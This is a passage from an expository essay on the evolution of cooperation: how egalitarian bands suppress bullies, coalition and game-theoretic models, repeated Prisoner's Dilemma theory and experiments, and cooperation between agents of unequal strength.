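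Boehm's survey shows that people on several continents have punished would-be dictators, but it cannot show how common this is, because he used any source with useful information rather than a sample of societies. He had to examine scores of studies to find a few dozen usable reports. Few anthropologists saw an execution, and Boehm thinks that many of the reports came from band members' stories. His strongest evidence is that he knew of no nomadic band in which a bully had ruled for life or passed his power to a successor.

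A powerful shaman in Greenland was a possible exception. He had killed several people, his neighbours treated him with great "respect", and he was still unpunished when the observers' account ended. Boehm supposed that either somebody dealt with him later or the Greenlanders were unusual. The survey also does not show that punishment causes equality, because people who are already fairly equal for some other reason would find it easier to punish a bully.

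### When weaker agents choose to ally

Mathematical models can test whether self-interest alone would produce coalitions against the strong. *A model for leveling coalitions among primate males* (Pandit and van Schaik, 2003) defines a levelling coalition as one that takes some of a dominant male's advantages without changing anyone's rank. In the model, lower-ranking males get smaller payoffs, and a coalition's value is the sum of its members' payoffs. According to *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution* (Ihara, 2024), a coalition forms in this framework only if every member gains and the coalition is strong enough to beat the top male.

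If a male's share of matings measures his strength, a male who gets more than half is stronger than all the others combined, and no coalition can beat him. A male who gets 40 percent is vulnerable if the next three get 20, 15 and 12 percent, because their combined share is 47 percent. Levelling is therefore easier where high rank brings a smaller advantage. Pandit and van Schaik predict that mainly males of middle and low rank will join levelling coalitions, and that most partners will be close to each other in rank.

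However, the model assumes that males never gain by joining a stronger partner against a weaker target. Real primates often form such coalitions, which can protect a hierarchy instead of overturning it. Ihara collected 19 sets of observations of male monkeys and chimpanzees. In 14 of them, two higher-ranking males joined against a lower-ranking one more often than two lower-ranking males joined against a higher-ranking one.

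Ihara built three models to find out what makes the difference. In each, two of three animals fight over a prize, and the third can help either of them or stay out. A coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths multiplied by a number s, which measures how much they gain by working together. If a coalition loses, each member is harmed. In the first model, each winner gets the full prize, as when both allies rise in status. In the second, winners share the prize equally. In the third, they divide it in proportion to their strengths.

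Only the third model produces coalitions of the two weaker animals against the strongest. The table shows the helper's average payoff in the second and third models for animals with strengths 4, 3 and 2. The prize is worth 10, losing reduces the payoff by 2, and s is 2.

| Helper's choice | Equal shares | Shares by strength |
|---|---|---|
| Middle helps strongest | 4.13 | 3.50 |
| Middle helps weakest | 3.00 | 3.71 |
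| Weakest helps strongest | 3.60 | 2.27 |
| Weakest helps middle | 3.00 | 2.29 |

With equal shares, both weaker animals do best by joining the strongest, because a strong partner wins more often and takes no more of the prize than a weak one. When shares depend on strength, a strong partner takes a larger share. The middle animal then prefers to join the weakest and keep three fifths of the prize rather than join the strongest and keep three sevenths, even though it wins less often.

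A high value of s is also necessary. With these figures, the middle animal sides with the weakest only if s is above 1.6, and the weakest sides with the middle one only if s is above 1.9. If their strengths simply added (s = 1), both would help the strongest, even though together they could beat it by 5 to 4. In general, Ihara finds that the two weaker animals can support each other in this way only if s exceeds 1 + 3k for at least some combinations of strengths, where k is the cost of losing divided by the value of the prize.

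When the weaker animals do ally, they reduce inequality considerably. Suppose each pair is equally likely to fight. If nobody helped, the strongest, middle and weakest animals would average 3.62, 2.78 and 1.60. When each helper makes its best choice under the third model, the averages are 2.60, 2.61 and 2.28. The strongest animal no longer comes first, because both of the others turn against it whenever it fights.

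These results depend on how animals choose allies. Ihara also describes a model by Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt in which each animal knows only its own strength. Strong animals prefer to fight alone, so the two weakest can end up together even though they share the prize equally. Weak animals therefore have a reason to unite if stronger animals demand too much or don't want partners.

### How a whole group can unite

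Gavrilets and colleagues modelled larger groups in which individuals side with those they like rather than calculating who would be the best ally. Each individual's liking for every other starts at zero. Pairs come into conflict at random, and others who notice may take sides. They are more likely to support someone they like, regardless of which side they expect to win. After a fight, winners like one another more and opponents like one another less. In the standard version, losers on the same side also become somewhat closer. These feelings fade with time.

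Early alliances can therefore strengthen themselves. Two individuals who happen to win together are more likely to help each other next time, which makes them more likely to win again. The researchers simulated groups of 10, 20 and 30 with very unequal strengths. At first, someone who noticed a fight and considered helping a given fighter had only a 5 percent chance of doing so. As the researchers increased group size, raised the chance that bystanders noticed a fight, or made past feelings fade more slowly, groups could switch suddenly from having no alliances to having at least one whose members always supported each other.

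This abrupt change did not always make the group more equal. Members of the same alliance did about equally well, whatever their individual strengths, but one alliance could do much better than another. A single alliance of everyone formed only when the researchers added births and deaths and let newcomers inherit most of a parent's or role model's likes and dislikes. Larger alliances then won more fights, so their members attracted or produced more successors, and the largest alliance could absorb the whole group within several generations.

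*The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (Calmettes and Weiss, 2017) found a more direct switch to a coalition of everybody. The model had 15 men who wanted to dominate and resented being dominated. Gossip let them form coalitions, and a coalition's score was its members' combined strength multiplied by a factor for how well they could gossip. When this factor reached about 0.15, the whole group sometimes displaced the strongest man. Above about 0.35, the group stayed in charge permanently.

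At a factor of 0.15, the whole group scores about 15 percent of everybody's combined strength, so it outranks any man who has less than that share. A smaller coalition has less combined strength and almost the same factor, so it scores less, which is why none took over first. The sudden change therefore depends on assuming that extra members make a coalition stronger while barely changing its factor, at least in a group of this size.

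These two models show how equality could emerge among people who do not want it for its own sake, but they cannot show that it did. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that better memory and awareness pushed early humans past the tipping point, but they say researchers still need to establish whether apes and humans lie on opposite sides of it.

### Who will pay the cost of resisting?

When somebody stops a bully, all his victims gain, including those who didn't help. Suppose a bully takes 2 meals from each of five people. They can stop him if at least three resist, but resisting costs each person 1 meal. A person who resists alone loses 3 meals instead of 2. If exactly three resist, each of them loses 1 meal and would lose 2 by dropping out, so the coalition can last. But the other two lose nothing, so everyone would prefer to let three others resist.

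Real resistance can be far more dangerous. Boehm notes that when a violent man has intimidated a band, whoever speaks up first may be risking his life. Lee described how some !Kung tried to execute a repeat killer in daylight and hurt or killed other people as well. Groups can partly solve this problem by reducing the danger. People can complain in private until they know that others agree, and an ambush is safer than an open fight. Ridicule carries very little risk for each person when everyone joins in.

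People can also choose to help only if enough others do. In a 2010 model of coordinated punishment by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, individuals signal that they are willing to punish a defector, and they act only if enough others signal too. Each punisher also loses less when punishing in a group. Even a few punishers in a population of defectors can therefore spread, because they avoid most of the losses they would suffer by acting alone.

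Bystanders sometimes have a direct interest in helping a bully's victim. Zeng and colleagues discuss Gavrilets's finding that levelling is more likely when each additional resource is worth more than the last. A bully who keeps winning then pulls further ahead, so bystanders have a reason to help his current victim before he becomes too strong for them.

Calmettes and Weiss tested whether free-riders would prevent their coalition of everybody from forming. They gave each possible coalition a random score between 0 and 1 for how fully its members would contribute, and multiplied its strength by that score. The whole group still took over, at a gossip factor of 0.18 instead of 0.15, but the final coalition always had a contribution score above 0.95. So the group can unite if it happens on a combination of people who hardly cheat, but the test does not explain why they don't cheat.

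Coordination is especially important against human rulers, who are almost never stronger than all their subjects combined and so depend on supporters. The political scientist Barry Weingast modeled this in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) as a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can mistreat either group or both, and stays in power unless both groups resist. Each group loses something if it resists.

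A simple example shows why the ruler has the advantage. Suppose each of the two groups earns 8 a year, the ruler can take 3 from either of them, and resisting costs a group 1. If the ruler takes from both, each gets 7 by joining a successful revolt and 5 by submitting. But a group that resists alone gets only 4, so each will resist only if it expects the other to resist too. If the ruler takes from only one group, the other keeps 8 by doing nothing and gets 7 by helping, so it has no immediate reason to help the victims, who can't succeed alone.

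The spared group has a reason to help if it expects to need help itself. Suppose it will lose 1 now if it helps, but 3 in every later year if it refuses, because nobody will defend it. Helping is then worthwhile if the chance of another year is at least one in four. But a ruler who can convince the group that it will always be safe removes this reason. Repeated play can therefore allow the ruler to exploit one group forever with the other's support.

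Weingast's solution is for citizens to agree in advance on what a ruler may not do. A constitution can help even if no court can enforce it, because each group can use it to predict when the other is likely to resist. In his example, England after the revolution of 1688, the opposing parties agreed on limits to royal power, and a king who exceeded those limits could expect both to resist him. The rules of a nomadic band may work in a similar way. If everybody regards giving orders as an offence, people don't have to decide each time whether somebody has gone too far.

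### When the winning coalition becomes the bully

Removing a dictator does not settle how the others should divide what they have. Suppose three equally strong people must divide 10 meals by majority vote. A and B can agree to take 5 each and leave C with nothing. C can then offer B 6 meals and keep 4, which is better for both of them. But A can then offer C 5 meals and keep 5, leaving B with nothing. Whatever division is agreed on, two of the three can always do better by making a new deal.

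Even an equal division is unstable. If each person gets 3⅓ meals, any two can do better by taking 5 each. In fact, under any division, some pair can gain by breaking away. To prevent this, each of the three pairs would already need to have all 10 meals, which adds up to 30. Each person belongs to two pairs, so that sum counts every meal twice. The division would therefore require 15 meals, and there are only 10.

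Constantly changing coalitions can be fair over many votes. If each pair is equally likely to win each time, everyone gets 5 meals in two votes out of three, on average, or 3⅓ meals per vote. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 1983 that such instability can help a political system survive, because today's losers have a good chance of winning later and so have a reason to keep accepting the rules.

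But coalitions may last, because B could turn down C's offer of 6 meals for fear that A and C would then combine and leave B with nothing. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, showed in 1944 how this fear could support a convention under which two players split the prize equally and the third gets nothing. If A and B are brothers who always side with each other, C can lose every time despite being as strong as either of them. Equal power between individuals therefore protects each of them only if coalitions can change or something restrains the winning coalition.

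Bands restrain majorities partly by seeking consensus. Boehm argues that a group must be almost unanimous before it punishes someone, because otherwise the offender's allies may fight back and split the group. The need for near-unanimity also makes it harder for a bare majority to exploit the rest. Some exploitation is still possible, since Boehm reports that a band may put strong pressure on a minority to give way. A minority can refuse more easily if it can leave for another band.

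The men who keep one another equal may also dominate everybody else. Boehm found that equality in nomadic bands often applies more to men than to women, and that men often have authority over their wives and children at home. Similarly, Hume wrote in 1751 that men, when united, were strong enough everywhere to maintain a tyranny over women, but that women could commonly break up the alliance.

In one simulation by Gavrilets and colleagues, the largest alliance stayed fairly stable as long as it excluded at least one person. Successful fights against outsiders strengthened its members' ties. Once it had absorbed everybody, members could only fight among themselves, and it quickly broke up. An alliance of the whole group did last under other conditions, such as when individuals remembered past fights for longer.

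### Were early humans equal?

Boehm believes that people lived in egalitarian bands for thousands of generations before hierarchical societies began to appear within the last 12,000 years. He bases this mainly on recent nomadic hunter-gatherers, whom he found to be egalitarian on every continent where he had evidence. If early humans lived in a similar way, they may also have controlled bullies similarly.

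Some hunter-gatherers, however, were relatively settled and had hierarchies, such as the Kwakiutl of the north-west coast of America and the Calusa of Florida. Settlement does not always lead to hierarchy, since the Tolowa and Coastal Yurok lived in permanent villages and stored food but kept their leaders weak. The anthropologists Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that societies before farming were probably diverse, and that some were large, settled and unequal. People could have settled wherever food was plentiful, including places that farmers later took over.

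Recent nomads also differ from ancient ones because they have dealt with farmers, traders and governments. Anthropologists collected some of Boehm's evidence after the people they studied had settled around missions. Outside influence could have distorted the record in either direction. Boehm suspects that colonial rule discouraged executions, so earlier bands may have killed bullies more often than reported.

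Fossils provide only indirect evidence, since teeth can show that males had less use for biting but not whether they formed coalitions. *Ardipithecus*, an early relative of humans, had smaller canines than male apes that use theirs as weapons. Ihara suggests coalitions might explain this, since strong, aggressive males may have done worse once weaker males could unite against them. Other researchers attribute the smaller canines to monogamy, which would have reduced fighting over mates.

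Even if early bands were equal, people did not lose the ability to dominate or to recognise dominance. Zeng and colleagues cite experiments in which infants between 6 and 10 months old expected larger or stronger characters to get their way. They also review evidence that dominance still affects influence and reproductive success in human groups. This evidence is compatible with Boehm's account, in which bands suppressed the urge to dominate without eliminating it.

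It may also help explain why hierarchy returned. Gavrilets and colleagues speculate that new technology let some people control weapons, food and information. These advantages would have made people much less equal in strength and made numbers matter less in a fight, so a coalition of everyone else could no longer be sure of winning.

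## Does repeated play favour cooperation or only permit it?

Tit-for-tat can persist once everybody uses it, but so can permanent defection, however long each match lasts. A long future therefore makes cooperation possible without ruling out defection, and theorists disagree about whether it also favours cooperation.

### The folk theorem

Game theorists have known since the 1950s that repetition creates many equilibria. They call this result the folk theorem because it was common knowledge before anybody published it. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can always secure at least 1 point a round by defecting every time. According to the theorem, players can sustain in equilibrium any pattern of moves that gives them both an average of more than 1, if δ, the chance of another round, is close enough to 1.

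The proof uses permanent retaliation, in which both players follow the pattern until either departs from it, and then both defect for ever. A player who departs gains at most 2 points in that round but gets only 1 point in each later round, which is less than the pattern would have given on average. Even if that difference is small, it adds up to more than 2 points when the future is long enough.

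Some of these patterns are very unequal. Suppose A and B both cooperate in odd-numbered rounds, but in even-numbered rounds A defects while B cooperates. A averages 4 points a round and B averages 1.5. If B refuses this pattern, both defect permanently and get 1 point a round. The pattern is an equilibrium once δ reaches about 0.84, even though A gains six times as much as B relative to permanent defection.

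The theorem therefore can't predict what players will do. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey of experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), quotes the economist Jean Tirole, who called the number of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". Economists have often assumed that players will settle on an equilibrium to which no alternative is better for both of them. That assumption needs evidence, because the theorem doesn't support it.

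### Why no strategy is safe for good

Evolution might favour some equilibria over others even if reasoning alone gives no grounds for choosing among them. Axelrod and Hamilton thought it would favour reciprocity, since a small cluster of tit-for-tat players can invade a population of defectors, but defectors can't invade a population of tit-for-tat players. But Boyd and Lorberbaum argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (1987) that no strategy without randomness can be evolutionarily stable in the repeated game.

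A strategy specifies what to do after every possible history of play, but two players who both use it produce only one history. A newcomer can behave exactly like the residents in that history and differ only in how it would respond to events that never happen among them. It earns the same as they do, so selection doesn't remove it, and its share of the population can rise or fall by chance. If it becomes common, it may let in a third strategy that could not have invaded the original residents. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion.

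With δ at 0.9, a cycle starts with everybody playing tit-for-tat and earning 30 points a match. Players who always cooperate also earn 30, so they can become common by chance. A defector earns 14 against tit-for-tat but 50 against somebody who always cooperates. Once players who always cooperate make up more than four ninths of the population, a rare defector earns more than 30 on average and begins to spread.

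This invasion may still fail. Defectors do best against unconditional cooperators, but as the unconditional cooperators' share shrinks, the defectors are left to face tit-for-tat. Under the replicator dynamics, defectors take over completely only if unconditional cooperators make up more than eight ninths of the population when the first defectors arrive.

Suppose they did, and everybody now defects and earns 10. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Among defectors it never sees cooperation to copy, so it also earns 10 and can spread by chance. An ordinary tit-for-tat player who then arrives earns 9 against a defector, but about 24 against a suspicious player, because the two take turns exploiting each other. When more than 7 percent of the population is suspicious, tit-for-tat earns more than 10 and spreads. It then replaces both the defectors and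 the suspicious players, and the cycle can start again. García and van Veelen's own example of the return to cooperation uses a player who cooperates twice before starting to copy.

The table shows how common the neutral newcomers must become at different values of δ before the population changes over.

| δ | Unconditional cooperators needed to end cooperation | Suspicious players needed to end defection |
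|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 89% | 7% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 0.7% |

When agents expect to interact for longer, it is harder for a population to move away from cooperation and easier for it to move away from defection. If these four strategies were the only ones, repetition would clearly favour cooperation, though cooperation could still collapse however long the interaction lasted.

Other strategies can also leave a tit-for-tat population open to exploitation, sometimes without relying on chance. If mutation keeps producing suspicious players in such a population, a player who overlooks a single defection earns 27 against them, while tit-for-tat earns 24. Selection then favours the more forgiving player, who can be exploited by someone who defects every other round.

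García and van Veelen simulated strategies of any length. They started with populations of defectors, set δ at 0.75 and used payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each new player had a one in 10,000 chance of mutating. Cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed. Large populations spent nearly all their time at one equilibrium or another. In earlier work, the researchers had found that indirect invasions caused more than 80 percent of the moves between equilibria in populations of more than 500 players.

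More complicated strategies would not stop the cycles, because the argument covers every strategy. García and van Veelen conclude that the amount of cooperation depends more on which new strategies arise and how often. In the first half of the cycle, for example, defectors that appear frequently reduce the share of unconditional cooperators before it reaches eight ninths of the population. Frequent invasions protected cooperation in the same way in Nowak and Sigmund's model of reputation.

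Mistakes can also expose the hidden differences between strategies that indirect invasions depend on. When players sometimes make the wrong move by accident, every possible history eventually occurs, so two strategies that respond differently to one no longer earn exactly the same. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* reports that a strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Some cooperative strategies can meet this condition, but permanent defection does too, since nothing does better than defection against a partner who will always defect. Mistakes can therefore make an equilibrium more secure, but they don't determine which one a population reaches.

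### Extortion and its limits

A player who gets a partner to cooperate may still not get a fair share. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that one player can use strategies called zero-determinant strategies to fix the relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other player does.

The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 gives a simple example. Suppose Ann never cooperates after Bill defects, and cooperates with probability 5/7 after he cooperates. Over a long match, she therefore cooperates in five rounds for every seven in which he does.

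| Rounds in which Bill cooperates, out of 100 | Rounds in which Ann cooperates | Bill's total | Ann's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 50 | 150 − 70 = 80 | 210 − 50 = 160 |
| 100 | about 71 | about 114 | about 229 |

Ann gets twice as much as Bill in every row. Bill can raise his payoff only by raising hers by twice as much, and he does best by always cooperating. If both always cooperated, each would get 200.

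Bill could refuse to cooperate until Ann offers better terms, much as people reject low offers in the ultimatum game. Ann would lose more than he would while the dispute lasted. But Bill would have to understand what she is doing and believe that she might change. A player who only moves towards whatever earns more will give in.

A zero-determinant player can even set a partner's average payoff. If Ann cooperates with probability 2/3 after Bill cooperates and 1/3 after he defects, he averages 1 point a round whatever he does. Each time he cooperates, he loses 1 point but gains 1 back, on average, from her next move.

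Extortion does much worse in an evolving population, because extortioners meet each other. Each tries to cooperate less often than the other, so both stop cooperating and earn 0 a round. In a population of unconditional cooperators, who earn 2 a round from each other, an extortioner earns about 2.3 and spreads at first. Extortioners stop spreading when they reach one fifth of the population, where they and the cooperators earn the same. They cannot invade a population of tit-for-tat players, who copy their defections, so both sides soon earn nothing.

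Extortioners can nevertheless help a population move away from defection. Among defectors they do no worse than anyone else, so they can become common by chance. An unconditional cooperator loses 1 a round to a defector but gains about 1.1 from an extortioner, so unconditional cooperators can invade once extortioners make up nearly half of the population. García and van Veelen cite 2013 work by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, who found that extortion can catalyse cooperation but is never a stable outcome.

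Zero-determinant strategies can also be fair. Tit-for-tat, for example, keeps the two players' average payoffs equal over a very long match, so a partner can earn more only by raising both payoffs. In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) simulated a selfish learner facing various fixed strategies. The learner ended up defecting against most of them. It quickly learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat. It also learned to cooperate with win-stay, lose-shift, but slowly and sometimes at its partner's expense along the way.

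McAvoy and colleagues then extended the idea to games in which the payoffs change from round to round. Their method lets one agent learn, from experience alone, how to keep both payoffs equal or nearly equal, without negotiating with its partner or appealing to an authority. The method assumes that neither agent has a built-in advantage, and it helps only if the partner is trying to increase its own payoff. It shows how one patient player could lead a selfish partner to cooperate, but not that such players would spread.

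### Whether a longer memory helps

Tit-for-tat depends only on the other player's last move, and earlier work on isolated pairs had suggested that longer memory brings no advantage. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, instead studied whole populations whose members play with their neighbours on a network and tend to copy those who do well. They calculated how large b/c must be before players cooperate more than half of the time.

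In one example network, the benefit would have to be 10 times the cost for cooperation to be favoured if neighbours played only once. According to their formulas, endless repetition without mistakes reduces this to 3.4 times if players remember their partner's last move, and to 1.9 times if they also remember their own. Longer memories reduce it further, but only when another round is likely, because short matches leave little to remember.

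Mistakes undo much of this advantage. For players who follow a fixed rule based only on their partner's last move, any rate of error removes the benefit of repetition. Players who also use their own last move can tolerate a few mistakes, but frequent mistakes make repetition a disadvantage.

These results assume that payoffs only slightly affect whom players copy, and that experimenting players pick a new strategy at random from a given set. The results could change under strong selection or with a different source of new strategies. They are compatible with García and van Veelen's cycles, since a longer memory could increase the share of time a population spends cooperating even if cooperation still collapses occasionally.

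### What people do in the laboratory

Economists can control δ by telling people the chance that each round will be followed by another. In a 1978 study by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan, each subject played one repeated game at each value of δ against a programmed opponent. In the first round, 19 percent cooperated when δ was about 0.1 and 36 percent when it was about 0.9, a modest effect for such a large change in δ.

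Later experimenters let people play many matches, each with a fixed partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 such papers, with 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of δ and payoffs. The table shows their estimates of how many people would cooperate in the first round of a match with payoffs equivalent to 4, 3, 1 and 0.

| Match | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 49% | 55% | 62% |
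| 7th | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| 15th | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly responded to the chance of another round. With experience, players cooperated less when another round was unlikely and more when it was likely. With these payoffs, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation once δ reaches one third, so cooperation is an equilibrium in the middle column, where δ is 0.5. Yet after 14 matches, half of the players there still began by defecting.

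Such failures were common. Across all the experiments, 49 percent of people opened the seventh match by cooperating where mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 14 percent where it was not. By the fifteenth match, the figures were 53 and 17 percent. In one experiment with payoffs equivalent to the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, δ was 0.75, well above the threshold of 1/2, yet only about half of the subjects opened the seventh match by cooperating.

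One reason is that the threshold ignores the sucker's payoff. It is calculated as if the partner will cooperate until provoked, but a real player has to worry about being the only one who cooperates. Dal Bó and Fréchette measure this risk as the probability a player must give to the partner using permanent retaliation, rather than permanent defection, before cooperation is the better choice. With the usual payoffs, that probability is 1/17 when δ is 0.9, the same share that tit-for-tat needed to spread among defectors, and 1/5 when δ is 0.75. If the sucker's payoff fell from 0 to −15 with δ still at 0.75, the probability would rise to 4/5, although the equilibrium threshold would still be 1/2. In an experiment with payoffs equivalent to these, almost nobody cooperated.

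People cooperated at high rates only when cooperation was worthwhile even with little trust in the partner. When the partner had to be more than 50 percent likely to cooperate for it to be worthwhile, people cooperated about as rarely as those who play only once. When a likelihood below 50 percent was enough, many still defected, but 63 percent opened with cooperation by the fifteenth match.

The temptation to cheat also made a great difference. In one set of experiments with δ at 0.75, an estimated 66 percent of subjects always defected when they could gain about 5 points on the usual scale by cheating a cooperator. Nobody did when they could gain only about 0.2 points, although the loss from being cheated was also smaller in that version.

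Luck also affected whether people cooperated. They were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, even though they were now usually playing someone else, and 6 points more likely if the previous match had lasted 15 rounds instead of 5. Where the risk is finely balanced, two groups with the same payoffs and δ could therefore develop different habits.

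These experiments are good evidence that repetition favours cooperation when the game is likely to last and the risk is small. Close to the threshold, repetition seems only to permit it. Both findings need qualifying, because nearly half the subjects cooperated in their first match even when a second round was very unlikely, which suggests that they brought cooperative habits with them. Laboratory sessions are also too short to test for indirect invasions. Most subjects used permanent defection, permanent retaliation or tit-for-tat, and in most experiments very few cooperated unconditionally.

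### Competition between groups

If repetition leaves many equilibria open, something else may determine which one a group reaches. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed in *Group Selection among Alternative Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (1990) that competition between groups does this. Groups that happen to settle on a better equilibrium may survive more often, win more conflicts or found more new groups, spreading their norms.

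Biologists have long doubted that selection between groups can favour self-sacrifice. In a one-shot dilemma, defectors who move into a cooperative group do better than its members, so the difference between groups soon disappears. In repeated play, however, a lone defector does worse than the residents of a tit-for-tat group, and a lone tit-for-tat player does worse than the residents of a group of defectors. As long as newcomers are few, selection within each group works against newcomers who break its norm, so the groups stay different and selection between them remains possible.

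Boyd and Richerson found that the better norm could spread even if groups were large, people often moved between them and a defeated group merely scattered. Its spread depended on two main conditions. New groups had to draw a large share of their founders from a single existing group, and people had to adopt successful local behaviour quickly relative to the rate of migration. The second condition is more likely to hold for culture than for genes, since people can learn a new group's customs within a lifetime.

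Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis gave competition a larger role in *A Cooperative Species* (2011). They objected that the folk theorem shows that cooperative equilibria exist but not how a population could find one or stay there, especially when many people interact and each sees only part of what the others do. They argued that people make sacrifices to cooperate and to punish cheats, even when they can expect no return, and that conflict between early human groups helped these tendencies evolve. Their theory therefore has to explain self-sacrifice as well as the choice among equilibria, which makes it harder to defend than Boyd and Richerson's.

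One problem is that the process is slow. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of how often groups in New Guinea had broken up to estimate that a beneficial norm would usually take 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. That could explain slow changes over prehistory but not a norm that spreads within a few decades. People can also copy a prosperous neighbour without any group being destroyed. This would spread norms faster, but it would rely on individuals wanting to do better for themselves.

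Researchers also disagree about how much early groups fought. In 2013, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined killings in 21 mobile forager societies and concluded that most were homicides or feuds rather than acts of war. The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that costly punishment, which people readily use in laboratory games, is rare in small societies. If he is right, Bowles and Gintis have less self-sacrifice to explain than they think.

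Finally, competition between groups rewards whatever helps a group win, which may be trust among its members or a commander who can force them to fight. The folk theorem allows both fair and very unequal arrangements, and a despotic group with a strong army could displace a fair one. Group competition can therefore explain the disappearance of wasteful equilibria more easily than it can explain fairness.

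### What would settle the question

The most direct test would use many separate populations with the same δ and the same payoffs, some starting with mostly cooperators and others with mostly defectors. Experimenters would gradually replace the players and let newcomers learn from those already there. If repetition favours cooperation, most populations should reach it however they began, and should recover it after a collapse. If repetition only permits cooperation, a population's starting mix and early chance events should predict its later behaviour.

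The experimenters could then let some of the populations compete, with members of less successful populations joining or copying more successful ones. If cooperation spread only in the competing populations, the result would support Boyd and Richerson. The experiment would have to run for many generations of players, because experimenters who stopped early could mistake one phase of a cycle for the final outcome.

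Researchers also need to measure how people come up with new strategies, because the models' results depend on which new strategies appear and how often. Simulations can vary both freely, so agreement among them proves little without that measurement. Historical records could help show how much competition between groups matters. If isolated societies with similar amounts of repeated contact developed similar norms independently, that would strengthen the case for repetition. If the norms mostly arrived with conquerors, migrants or admired neighbours, that would strengthen the case for competition.

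## Can cooperation last when one agent is much stronger?

The thresholds for repeated play assume that both players lose the same amount when cooperation breaks down. A much stronger player may lose little or nothing, because it can do the work alone, find another partner or take what it wants by force. If one of these options is good enough, the weaker player has nothing to threaten the stronger one with.

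### How strength raises the threshold

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, two players who always cooperate get 2 points a round each. Suppose that when cooperation breaks down, the weaker player gets 0 a round and the stronger player gets x. If the stronger player defects against a partner who uses permanent retaliation, it gets 3 points now and x in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

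2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δx/(1 − δ), or, rearranged, δ ≥ 1/(3 − x).

For any cost and benefit, the threshold is c/(b − x).

| Outside option x | Stronger player's loss per round if cooperation ends | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Average match length at that δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1/3 | 1.5 rounds |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 rounds |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 3 rounds |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 11 rounds |
| 2 or more | none | none | no finite length |

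Once x reaches 2, the stronger player does at least as well without its partner as with it, so it has no reason to pass up the extra point it can gain by cheating.

The weaker player can still offer better terms. Suppose x is 2.5, and the weaker player helps in every round but asks for help in only two rounds out of five. The stronger player then averages 2.6 and the weaker one 0.2. Both do slightly better than they would apart, so the deal can last if they expect to keep playing for long enough. When x reaches 2⅔, any terms good enough for the stronger player leave the weaker one with nothing. So as one player grows stronger, the other's share shrinks before cooperation ends.

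If the stronger player can gain by robbing its partner, the partner's outside option falls below zero. Suppose the weaker player loses 2 points a round when it is robbed. It would rather help every round and get nothing back, because it then loses only 1. The stronger player collects 3 points a round without a fight. This is tribute, but an onlooker would see one player helping steadily and no violence, and could not distinguish it from cooperation by counting acts of help.

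### Why gains from trade do not prevent seizure

In the earlier example of comparative advantage, A sold B a tool for two meals and ended up one meal better off than if it had worked alone. If A can instead take the two meals and keep working as before, it ends up two meals better off. A will therefore prefer to trade only if taking the meals would set A back by more than one meal through effort, injuries or lost business with others.

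A longer future does not necessarily protect B. If A seizes B's field instead of a few meals, A benefits from the field for as long as it would have benefited from trade. However patient A is, seizing the field is better for A if the field yields more than trade over the same period. Even a large gain from trade could be smaller than the field's yield.

Seizing what others produce also discourages them from producing it. Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding the Bullies*, ask why anyone would work with others to find food if a stronger individual can take it all. If B expects to lose every meal, B will cook less, so a bully who plans to return has a reason to leave something behind. The bully will hold back only as long as it needs B's future work, and may leave B barely enough to keep working.

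A weak partner is safer when it offers something that is hard to take, such as knowledge it can keep to itself, skilled work that is hard to supervise, or support in a fight. Its safety depends on whether the stronger agent needs its willing help, and a large surplus from cooperation does not guarantee that.

### Unequal incomes and unequal skills

Inequality does not always weaken cooperation. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) studied players who receive an income every round and decide how much to pay into a shared fund. Each payment is multiplied by the payer's productivity, and the players split the total equally. If two players each have a productivity of 1.6, every unit paid in gives each player 0.8, so the payer loses 0.2.

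Full cooperation can last only if each player expects to lose at least as much in future payments from the other as it saves by keeping its own income now. The table applies the researchers' formula to two players with a combined income of 100.

| Situation | Incomes | Productivities | Lowest δ that sustains full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Unequal incomes | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 |
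| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 |
| More productive player is richer | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 |
| Less productive player is richer | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | none |

In the last row, the rich player saves 26.25 by keeping its whole income, while the poor player's full payment is worth only 23.75 to the rich player. The poor player therefore cannot deter the rich one by withholding payment, however long the game lasts. Full cooperation can also be impossible between equally productive players if their incomes are too unequal. At a productivity of 1.6, this happens when one player has 80 percent or more of the income.

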